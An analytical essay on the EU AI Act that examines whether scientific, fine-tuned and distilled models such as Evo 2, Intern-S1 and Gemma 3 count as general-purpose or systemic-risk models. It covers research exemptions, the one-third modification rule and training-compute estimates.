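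Evo 2 is probably a better test case than ESM3. It was trained on DNA from organisms across the tree of life, and DNA encodes proteins as well as the signals that control when a cell makes them. Evo 2 can therefore help with questions about genes, RNA and proteins, while ESM3 is limited to proteins. If breadth within biology is ever enough to make a model general-purpose, a large genome model should qualify before a protein model does.

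## Are models built for science exempt, and does ordinary language bring them in?

A non-profit led the development of Evo 2, and a company developed ESM3. This difference could matter under the Act's research exemptions, though it doesn't affect whether either model is general-purpose. The exemptions cover work inside a laboratory and probably some free releases by universities, but not a scientific model that a company sells.

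Scientific models that work in ordinary language are usually general-purpose, because developers tend to build them on large language models. But the people who add the scientific training often have no duties, since the Guidelines don't treat them as the provider.

### The exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts a model from the entire Act if it was specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

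Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any kind of model from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies equally to a company developing a product and to a university. The last clause of Article 3(63) has much the same effect for general-purpose models.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that general-purpose models have separate exemptions, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention AI models without specifying general-purpose ones. The European Commission seems to disagree, since it cites Article 2(6) when explaining which general-purpose models the Act regulates.

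The pre-release exemption in Article 2(8) can't be taken entirely literally. Under the Guidelines, a company that expects a model to exceed 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before the main training run begins. Presumably the specific duty to notify takes priority over the general exemption once the company plans to put the model on the market.

### What is a "sole purpose"?

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a preprint from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) as exempting a model only if its developer built it solely for scientific research and uses it solely for that. Recital 109 is looser because it exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research. Pistillo doesn't rely on it, since a recital can't widen an exemption set by an article.

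The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research serves product development and can run at full production scale. The comparison suggests looking at an AI project's scale and purpose to tell which kind of research it is. Pistillo's examples of purely scientific models include a simulated fruit fly that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to study what drives animal behaviour.

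Scale is a poor guide to whether an AI model is built for science. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still purely scientific. Purpose is a more useful guide, though research often has both scientific and commercial results. Companies can also have a scientific purpose. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research as including applied and privately funded work. Wernick and Meding cite De Vries's view that the work of a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify as scientific research.

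Biological models are tools for doing science, but a company would struggle to argue that its protein model has a purely scientific purpose just because scientists are its only customers. Under Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any AI system "that may be used for the conduct of any research and development activity" remains subject to the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research and development. The recital refers to systems here, but it would be odd to apply the opposite principle to models.

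### What is a "commercial activity"?

A developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, the test is whether the supply happens in a business-related context. According to Wernick and Meding, this depends on factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist does not count.

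Wernick and Meding would interpret "commercial" broadly enough to include professional activity, and therefore universities. They argue that a narrower reading would defeat the Act's purpose, because many high-risk systems belong to public bodies. This argument is weak, because the Act also covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, and its definition of "putting into service" contains no commercial condition. A public authority's system could therefore be covered even if "commercial" had its ordinary meaning. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market, so the meaning of "commercial" matters much more.

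### Applying the exemptions to five models

Suppose a university publishes the weights of a large general-purpose model with a paper, under a licence that allows any use. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but says each case needs its own assessment. A single release unconnected to any business is probably not a commercial activity, in which case the university has no duties.

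The university would have more trouble with Article 2(6). Wernick and Meding think it covers only putting a model into service, for example in the university's own laboratory, and not publishing it. That seems too strict, because Article 2(6) excludes a kind of model from the whole Act, not just one way of using it. But a licence that allows any use makes it hard to claim that research is the model's only purpose. Pistillo cites an earlier paper by Hacker and colleagues that takes this view of public releases in general.

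Evo 2 is a less clear case than the university's model. The Arc Institute is a non-profit and published the weights, but it developed the model with Nvidia, which offers it through a commercial platform. If Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, the Arc Institute could argue that its own release wasn't commercial, but Nvidia's involvement would weaken that argument.

A scientific model is very probably not exempt if a company charges for access to it, because selling access is a commercial activity and drug companies can use the model to develop products. Hopkins says that ESM3-large and many future biological models fall outside the exemptions, which in her view cover only models developed solely for scientific research and not for commercial applications, though she doesn't set out a detailed legal argument. Wernick and Meding quote Mantelero's contrary view that the Act is "largely not applicable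 to research activities", but selling a research tool is not itself research.

Another developer might publish its weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. This would help a university much more than a company to show that its purpose was scientific. The licence would be especially weak evidence for a company that sells a larger version of the same model, because that company developed both at least partly for business reasons. The European Commission also doesn't accept research-only licences as open-source, so the provider would not qualify for the lighter duties for open-source models. Wernick and Meding consider it uncertain how far licences and disclaimers can limit a researcher's liability.

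A drug company might train a model and never release it. The European Commission still treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product to third parties. A model that a company uses to design the medicines it sells could meet this condition, depending on how "essential" the model is, since chemists can usually find drug candidates in other ways.

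*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses how firms could restructure their work to exploit the research and open-source exemptions, which is a good reason not to make them too generous. But researchers also need to know whether they may publish. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), particularly for pre-clinical research and product development.

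### What if someone else uses a research model commercially?

A start-up that builds a product on a university's model doesn't become the model's provider just by using it. Chapter V imposes no duties on mere users, and the European Commission says an employer buying access to a model already on the EU market needn't check that the model complies. If the university never placed its model on the market, there may be nobody with duties for it when the start-up begins selling its product.

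The European Commission partly closes this gap for models first supplied outside the EU. When a company builds such a model into a product for the EU market, the Commission considers the model itself to be on that market. The original developer is normally the provider, but if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model on the EU market, the company that built the product becomes the provider.

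A US university could therefore acquire duties because of a product it didn't help make, unless the exemption for scientific research protects it. A ban on commercial use might not prevent this, because it still allows European scientists to use the model, and the Guidelines don't explain whether such a ban counts as excluding the EU market. The university would be safer if its licence also expressly prohibited anyone from building the model into products for the EU.

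Commercial use by others shouldn't automatically end the original developer's exemption under Article 2(6), which depends on the purpose for which the developer made the model and put it into service. One company's breach of the licence is little evidence of that purpose. But if the developer knew that businesses would be among the main users, its claim to a solely scientific purpose would be much weaker. A company that trains the model further can itself become a provider under the one-third rule.

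### Models for weather, materials and chemistry

Most models for weather, materials and chemistry don't need a research exemption because they aren't general-purpose. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystal structures that should have the properties a user requests. Neither can write text, and both are much closer than a protein model to the Commission's example of a model for "weather patterns or physical systems".

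Microsoft's Aurora is more plausibly general-purpose. It has 1.3 billion parameters, more than the billion mentioned in recital 98, and its developers adapted it to forecast weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. But they trained it further for these uses, so the results are better evidence that Aurora can learn new tasks than that one released version can perform them all. Aurora is probably still too narrow, because all its tasks involve forecasting conditions on Earth.

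Chemistry models are harder to classify because chemists can write molecules as strings of characters. In a common notation called SMILES, ethanol is CCO. As with protein models, whether a model that reads and writes only SMILES generates language depends on whether a scientific notation counts as "language", and it probably doesn't. A model that can discuss ethanol in English clearly generates language, so whether it is general-purpose depends only on its compute and breadth.

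### Scientific models built on language models

Google's TxGemma predicts properties of possible medicines, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Google built it on Gemma 2, its family of language models. By the Commission's formula, the smallest Gemma 2 model (2.6 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens) took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the indicative criterion. The largest (27 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens) took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and meets it.

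Some versions of TxGemma only make predictions, while others can also hold a conversation. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a prediction-only version is part of the same general-purpose model as the Gemma 2 model it came from, and Google can't easily separate it by giving it a new name. This would make it harder for Google to argue that the prediction-only versions are too narrow to count as general-purpose.

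The same rule can give a provider more time to comply. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, so it has until August 2027. The European Commission accepts that this transition period may also cover new releases of an older model.

C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale University, analyses individual cells. It represents each cell as a list of gene names, with the most active genes first, so that a language model can process it. The largest version also uses the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Its developers describe a training collection of more than a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of what Google used to train Gemma 2. Even if Yale rather than Google counts as the modifier, one pass through that much data would take far less than a third of the original training compute.

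ether0 is the strongest candidate for the exception for narrow models. FutureHouse, an American non-profit, made it from a 24-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral AI, partly through reinforcement learning on about 640,000 chemistry problems. Users ask a question in English, and the model reasons in English before answering with a molecule. FutureHouse doesn't present it as a general chatbot. But FutureHouse probably doesn't need the exception, because its training almost certainly took much less than a third of the original compute.

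| Scientific model | Who made it? | Original model | Who is probably the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Google |
| C2S-Scale, largest version | Google and Yale | Gemma 2 | Google |
| ether0 | FutureHouse | Mistral Small 3 | Mistral AI, for the original model |
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Qwen3 | Alibaba, for the original model |

### Classifying Intern-S1

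Intern-S1, which Shanghai AI Laboratory released in July 2025, had far more scientific training. It can work with text, images, molecules, protein sequences and time series such as earthquake signals. The laboratory combined a Qwen3 language model from Alibaba with its own image component, then trained the result on 5 trillion more tokens, about half of them scientific.

The Qwen3 model activates 22 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

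C ≈ 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

With the image component, Intern-S1 activates 28 billion parameters. If all of them processed every token, the added training took:

C ≈ 6 × (28 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 18% of the original compute, well below the one-third threshold of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory also used reinforcement learning, but this would have needed almost as much compute as training on the 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It is unclear whether the earlier training of the image component counts as part of the modification.

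Intern-S1 is clearly general-purpose. It can converse about almost anything, and its total training compute was about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than fifty times the indicative criterion but below the systemic-risk threshold. Research exemptions are unlikely to matter, because the laboratory published the model under a licence that allows commercial use. But the laboratory is probably not the model's provider under the one-third rule. Alibaba is responsible for the original Qwen3 model, but if the laboratory is not a provider, nobody has to document the 5 trillion tokens used to turn Qwen3 into a scientific model.

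The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that training on trillions of scientific tokens and adding new kinds of input changed the model enough to make the laboratory its provider. The laboratory would also have been a provider if it had been unable to estimate Qwen3's training compute, because its own training used about 25 times the fixed threshold that would then apply.

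In February 2026 the laboratory released a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, with 22 billion active per token. If the laboratory built it from Intern-S1 and the Commission adds the two rounds of training together, about 5.6 trillion more tokens would take the total past one third of Qwen3's compute. The Guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications by the same outsider are counted together. They should be, because otherwise a company could avoid becoming a provider by splitting one large modification into several smaller ones.

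### When a general-purpose model operates a biological one

A developer can also give a general-purpose model access to a separate biological model without changing either. Suppose a laboratory connects a chatbot's model to Evo 2 and asks the chatbot in English to improve an enzyme. The general-purpose model proposes changes to the enzyme's gene, sends the new sequences to Evo 2, reads the scores and tries again, then explains the results. The user doesn't need to know how to operate Evo 2.

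This removes one of the main practical limits of a biological model, which is that users can't simply tell it what they want. It doesn't change how the Act classifies Evo 2, because it is the other model that can follow new kinds of request. The combination is an AI system containing two models, and Chapter V applies to each model separately.

If the general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, its provider has to consider this kind of use. The European Commission says that risk management includes a model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent, and refers providers to several parts of the Code of Practice. The sources of risk listed there include access to tools (among them other AI models), the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI models. Providers that sign the Code also agree to evaluate their model with tool access similar to what they expect in use.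 Hopkins notes that the Code counts biological attacks and accidents among systemic risks.

A careful provider should therefore test whether access to a well-known tool such as Evo 2 makes its general-purpose model more dangerous. But it can't test every combination, because there are hundreds of biological models and users can connect new ones after the evaluation. A provider that offers its model through an API can at least look for suspicious requests and block them, but it can't see which tools people connect to a model whose weights it has published.

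Even a thorough evaluation of the general-purpose model leaves much about Evo 2 unexamined. Evo 2's developer doesn't have to find out what an expert could do with it directly, whether someone could restore abilities the developer tried to remove, or whether a later version is more dangerous. If the laboratory uses a general-purpose model that isn't a systemic-risk model, neither developer has to assess the two models together.

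The Commission takes a broader approach to high-risk AI systems. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat connected systems as one if their combined purpose is high-risk, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The principle covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions. But it concerns how people use a system, and designing enzymes isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

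A company's design choices therefore affect how much of its biological capability the safety duties cover. A company that trains a systemic-risk language model directly on DNA must assess the resulting abilities as part of that model. If it puts the same abilities in a separate DNA model instead, it only has to assess what the language model can do with them, even though the DNA model could be just as useful to an expert who never uses the language model.

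## Do small and distilled models count?

A small language model usually counts as general-purpose if its own training took more than 10^23 FLOP, which even a model with 600 million parameters can reach. Distillation can give a small model abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training used, but the Guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. They are less clear on whether a company's small model is legally separate from the large model it was distilled from, and so whether it inherits systemic-risk status.

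### How distillation works

The simplest method trains the student on the teacher's written answers. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them and discards the poor answers, for instance by checking the results of maths problems. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, like any other text. The developer needs only the teacher's output, which anyone can buy through an API. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied outputs from GPT-4o to train its own model.

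The other method uses the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinary text shows a student only which token came next, whereas the teacher also shows how plausible the alternatives were. At each position, the student minimises:

L = −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the tokens v in the vocabulary

Here q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 0.7 and "large" 0.3, while the student gives both 0.5. The loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

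Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this kind of distillation for a family of small open-weight models. The vocabulary has 262,000 entries, so Google samples 256 of them at each position, sets the teacher's probabilities for the rest to zero and rescales the sampled probabilities. The developer needs detailed access to the teacher's probabilities, which normally means owning the teacher or having its weights.

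Some developers also build the student from part of the teacher. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI prunes a model with 24 billion parameters, cutting out layers and other components. The company then trains the smaller model to match the original's output probabilities, and repeats both steps to produce models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters.

### Two ways of counting training compute

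For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exemptions. The table applies both rules to a distilled model.

| What the compute was for | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
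|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights the student starts from | Probably | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private | No | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Calculating the teacher's probabilities | Probably not | Probably |
| Training the teacher | No | No |
| Evaluating the student | No | No |

A developer that generates private training data has to count the compute used for all the samples, including those it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

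This can matter a great deal for a small student. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion of them to train a student with 4 billion parameters:

Generating the data: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

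The student's cumulative compute exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the compute that counts towards the indicative criterion for general-purpose models is only a quarter of the required amount. The provider could argue that the student isn't general-purpose and therefore can't be a systemic-risk model. No developer is likely to generate so much text for so small a student, but the example shows that the two counts can give conflicting results. The developer could also remove the 10^25 FLOP from the student's total by publishing the dataset. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data, a reason that hardly applies to the company that generated it.

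The Commission doesn't explain why it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. One good reason is that outsiders often can't find out how much compute a commercial teacher took. Another is that including it would put every student of the largest models over 10^25 FLOP, even one that can do little more than simple translation.

### Small models on either side of the threshold

Google trained Gemma 3 4B, the second-smallest model in the family, on 4 trillion tokens:

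C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 4% below the threshold, well within the 30% error the Commission allows. The "4B" in the name is also rounded. The language part has 3.88 billion parameters, which lowers the estimate to 9.3 × 10^22. Including the 417 million parameters in the component that interprets images raises it to 1.03 × 10^23, just over the threshold. The lower figure is better because Google kept this component frozen and calculated its outputs in advance, so the main training run didn't update it. But the component was trained separately beforehand, and the Guidelines don't make clear whether that training counts at this tier.

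The estimate also covers only pre-training. Google then trained the model on a larger teacher model's outputs and used reinforcement learning, both of which update parameters. The model would cross the threshold only if this later stage used at least as much compute as training on about 290 billion more tokens.

The teacher's probabilities could make a bigger difference. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters, calculating its probabilities for 4 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute used for the student's own training. These probabilities serve the same purpose as written answers, and the Commission counts the generation of training data only towards the cumulative total. It would be odd to treat the two methods of distillation differently, although one could say that the compute for the probabilities contributes directly because each update depends on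 them.

One of the Commission's reference models makes this less certain. The annex estimates the compute for a language model with one billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours. These details match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained partly on the probabilities of larger Llama models. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) puts that model's training data at 9 trillion tokens. With that figure, the formula gives about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a twelfth of the Commission's estimate and below the threshold. Either the chips ran far more slowly than the Commission assumed, or they spent much of their time on the larger models' calculations. The hardware method counts all the work the chips did, so two methods that the Commission accepts may put the same distilled model on opposite sides of the threshold.

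The 600-million-parameter model in the annex has less than a sixth of Gemma 3 4B's parameters, but it meets the criterion because its developer trained it on nine times as many tokens. Whether it meets the criterion also depends on which parameters one counts. A large share of a small model's parameters are embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers the model can process. In Gemma 3 1B, the share is 30%. The Commission's formula uses all parameters, but a footnote calls the result "non-embedding compute". If the annex's model had the same share as Gemma 3 1B, leaving out embeddings would reduce its compute to 9.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

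| Model | Parameters, excluding image component | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | Too close to call |
| The annex's smallest model | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes, narrowly |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
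| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

The criterion probably ranks the two borderline models in the wrong order. Google describes Gemma 3 4B as competitive with the largest Gemma 2 model, whose training took over 20 times as much compute. That slightly overstates the smaller model's performance, since it scored higher on a set of competition maths problems (75.6% against 55.6%) but lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (43.6% against 56.9%). Still, it can hold a conversation, write code, work in many languages and answer questions about pictures, so it has as strong a claim as any model to the exception for broad models that miss the criterion. A model with 600 million parameters has a better claim to the opposite exception, for models that meet the criterion but lack general capabilities, because it may do many things without doing them competently.

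Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar pre-training for Gemma 3's successors but doesn't give the number of tokens, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The closest equivalent to Gemma 3 4B is E4B, which has 8 billion parameters, of which 4.5 billion are "effective" and the rest are extra embeddings. If Google again used 4 trillion tokens, training E4B took between 1.1 and 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which meets the criterion whichever parameter count is used.

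The smaller E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion. Training it on the same number of tokens would have taken 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP counting only effective parameters, or 1.2 × 10^23 counting all of them. Google says E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, which is clearly in scope. E2B does better on competition maths (37.5% against 20.8%) and worse on MMLU-Pro (60.0% against 67.6%). Some of the improvement may come from a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This mode uses extra compute for every answer, and neither of the Commission's counts includes compute used after training.

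### DeepSeek's R1 distillations

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions.

DeepSeek is therefore an outsider modifying another company's model, and the one-third rule applies. The relevant original is the base model, because R1 supplied only text. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the base had processed 18 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek would have needed 6 trillion to reach a third of its compute:

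6 trillion tokens ÷ 800,000 examples = 7.5 million tokens per example

That is longer than any reasoning model's answer. At a generous 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data comes to 8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the base model's training. If DeepSeek had been unable to estimate Alibaba's compute, the fixed value of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have applied, and the examples would still have needed to average more than 200,000 tokens to reach it.

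Under the Guidelines, DeepSeek is very probably not the provider of these models. Alibaba and Meta are responsible for the originals, and nobody has to document the 800,000 examples. But the distillation changed what the models could do. In the test of generality by Burden and colleagues, a small reasoning model that had learned from a much larger one outscored Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model. Distillation can change a model significantly with about a thousandth of the compute that the one-third rule requires, because the model learns from the outputs of one that already has the abilities.

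R1 itself was probably not a systemic-risk model. With 37 billion parameters active per token, it would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The calculation would be the same even if the teacher were far above the threshold. A developer who trains a new student from scratch on such a teacher's answers is the student's provider, but has safety duties only if the student itself qualifies as a systemic-risk model.

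### Is a company's small model a separate model?

The Guidelines are more ambiguous about a company that distils its own large model into a small one. In paragraph 23, the European Commission says that techniques such as distillation and quantisation (storing weights with less precision) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and counts anything the provider later develops "downstream" of that run as the same model.

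On one reading, this makes a student part of its teacher. The teacher needed its pre-training to produce the answers or probabilities the student learns from, so the student is downstream of that run, and the paragraph mentions distillation by name. The drafting history supports this reading. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the April draft allowed a provider's own later development to create a new model, but the final text doesn't. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that providers must take the original model's compute into account for distilled versions. A student distilled from a systemic-risk model would then be a systemic-risk model too.

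The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Gemma 3 4B had such a run, on 4 trillion tokens, so it should have its own lifecycle and be treated as a separate model from its teacher. Under the annex, a provider also need not count the compute used to train a teacher. This is hard to reconcile with the reading in Technology's Legal Edge, because if every in-house student were the same model as its teacher, the teacher's training would be the student's training, and it would make little sense to exclude it.

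The annex adds that the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently thought that a teacher and a student could be the same model, perhaps in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own earlier outputs. The clause is probably only meant to prevent double counting. Read literally, it would let a provider leave out all of that model's original training, which can't be right, because the Commission also requires providers to count all compute that updated the parameters.

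Paragraph 23 and the annex are compatible if the origin of a student's weights determines whether it is a new model. A quantised or pruned model keeps weights from the original run, so it is the same model, and the annex requires the provider to include the compute used to train those weights. A student that starts from random weights and has its own large pre-training run is a new model. This seems the best reading, though the Commission hasn't confirmed it.

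It would lead to very different results for two models of similar size, because Gemma 3 4B would be separate from its teacher, while Ministral 3 3B, which Mistral AI pruned from a larger model, would not be separate from its parent. Mistral AI trained the Ministral 3 family on one to three trillion tokens. For the smallest model, that took between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the criterion of 10^23. But the parent has 24 billion parameters and would have passed 10^23 FLOP after about 0.7 trillion tokens, so the 3-billion-parameter model is very probably in scope if the parent's training counts. *Ministral 3* supports counting it, because it describes the whole process as a form of "continual pretraining of the parent model".

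### Does a student inherit systemic-risk status?

The table shows the likely answers when the teacher is a systemic-risk model.

| How the small model came about | Same model as the teacher? | Does it inherit systemic-risk status? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider quantises the teacher | Yes | Yes |
| The provider prunes the teacher, then distils | Probably | Probably |
| The provider trains a student from random weights in its own large run | Probably not | Probably not |
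| An outsider trains a new student on the teacher's answers | No | No |
| An outsider fine-tunes a third company's model on the teacher's answers | No | No, but it may keep the base's status |

The third row matters most, because it covers many of the small models that large AI companies offer. If such a student inherited its teacher's systemic-risk status, its provider would take on the safety duties and lose any open-source exemptions. Gemma 3's teacher could plausibly have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since Google describes the teacher for the later training stage only as large. If it was, inheritance would make every Gemma 3 model a systemic-risk model, including the one-billion-parameter version, which scores 14.7% on MMLU-Pro.

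A provider could try to rebut that classification, which would be easy if Gemma 3 1B were assessed on its own. But if the student and teacher are legally one model, it isn't clear that the provider could make the argument for the student alone.

Treating the student as a separate model also has a drawback, because a very capable student could stay far below 10^25 FLOP. No presumption applies there, so the Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it.

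### How the Code of Practice treats smaller siblings

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduces the burden for small models that do have systemic-risk status. It requires a full risk assessment before a systemic-risk model goes on the market, but providers don't have to repeat earlier work on that model if it is still appropriate. Under the Code, providers should also consider what they know about similar models when identifying risks.

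The Code further reduces what providers must do for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for similarly safe or safer models.

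This makes inheritance less burdensome than it sounds, and a company with a well-tested flagship might not object to it. The clause may also suggest that the drafters expected some of a flagship's small siblings to be systemic-risk models. But it is weak evidence that distillation gives them that status, because a mid-sized model can exceed 10^25 FLOP through its own training.

The condition about similar safeguards should prevent some small models from relying on the assessment of a larger model in the same family. A company can screen requests to a large model that it offers only through an API, but not to a small version whose weights anyone can download. The small model may therefore carry more risk even if it is less capable.

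### How much capability passes to the student?

Mistral AI compared its students with the 24-billion-parameter model they came from, before any training to follow instructions.

| Test | Original, 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
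| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

The smallest student has an eighth of the original's parameters. It scores 87% as high as the original on MMLU and 92% as high on GPQA, but only 75% and 64% as high on the two tests of factual recall. All three students beat the original at maths, so some of their ability must come from the new training data rather than the teacher.

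A small model has less room to store facts, so it makes sense that it loses them first. A similar pattern appears in the title of *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026). But distillation doesn't necessarily worsen recall compared with ordinary training. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, a distilled model scored 13.0 on Natural Questions after 220 billion tokens, while a model trained in the usual way scored 10.2 after 500 billion. Across six tests, the distilled model averaged 44.4, ahead of the other's 43.0 and level with Gemma 3 1B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

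Inherited weights help even more when the further training is short. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares two models with 4 billion parameters, one pruned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and one trained from scratch. After 30 billion tokens of training each, the pruned model averaged 69.4% on eight tests and the other averaged 55.5%. If the original Llama's training isn't counted, both used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. This is a good reason for the Commission to count the compute used to train inherited weights.

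Pruning doesn't always work so well. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public model whose developers removed half of a Llama model's layers, then trained the smaller model by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K's school maths problems and 34% on a programming test. None of the eight tests in *Small LLMs* requires a long worked solution, so they may overstate how well pruned models perform. However, the pruned model's scores are from before its developers gave it additional training in maths, code and following instructions, after which they reported better results.

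A stronger teacher doesn't always make a better student. Mistral AI found that a stronger teacher didn't help during pre-training, though it did in later stages. Google DeepMind notes that earlier studies also favoured smaller teachers for small students, but suspects this was because of how those studies were set up. If Mistral AI is right, the compute used to train a teacher is a poor guide to what its student can do, which gives the Commission another reason to leave that compute out. The better criticism of the Guidelines is that they put nothing in its place, so the student's own compute is also a poor guide.

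By 2026, small models could come close to the largest ones in some respects. In June, Gemma 4 31B scored 1,451 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1,508. With that gap, people would prefer Gemma's answer about 42% of the time. Gemma 4 31B would have needed around 54 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. But Arena measures which answers people like, and a gap that looks small there can be much larger on difficult scientific or cyber tasks.

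### Hazardous knowledge and safeguards

None of these comparisons between students and teachers tests hazardous knowledge, such as how to grow or modify a pathogen. The results on factual recall suggest that a small student would lose much of the obscure detail its teacher knew. It would probably keep more of the teacher's ability to reason about a problem, plan and correct mistakes.

Missing facts are also easier to replace than missing reasoning. Google DeepMind tested two Gemma 4 models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, with and without a search tool. With search, the model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active at a time, rose from 8.7% to 17.2%, and the 31-billion-parameter model rose from 19.5% to 26.5%. Search helped the weaker model more, though it still scored lower. A distilled model that lacks a dangerous detail may therefore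 still be useful to someone who can look it up.

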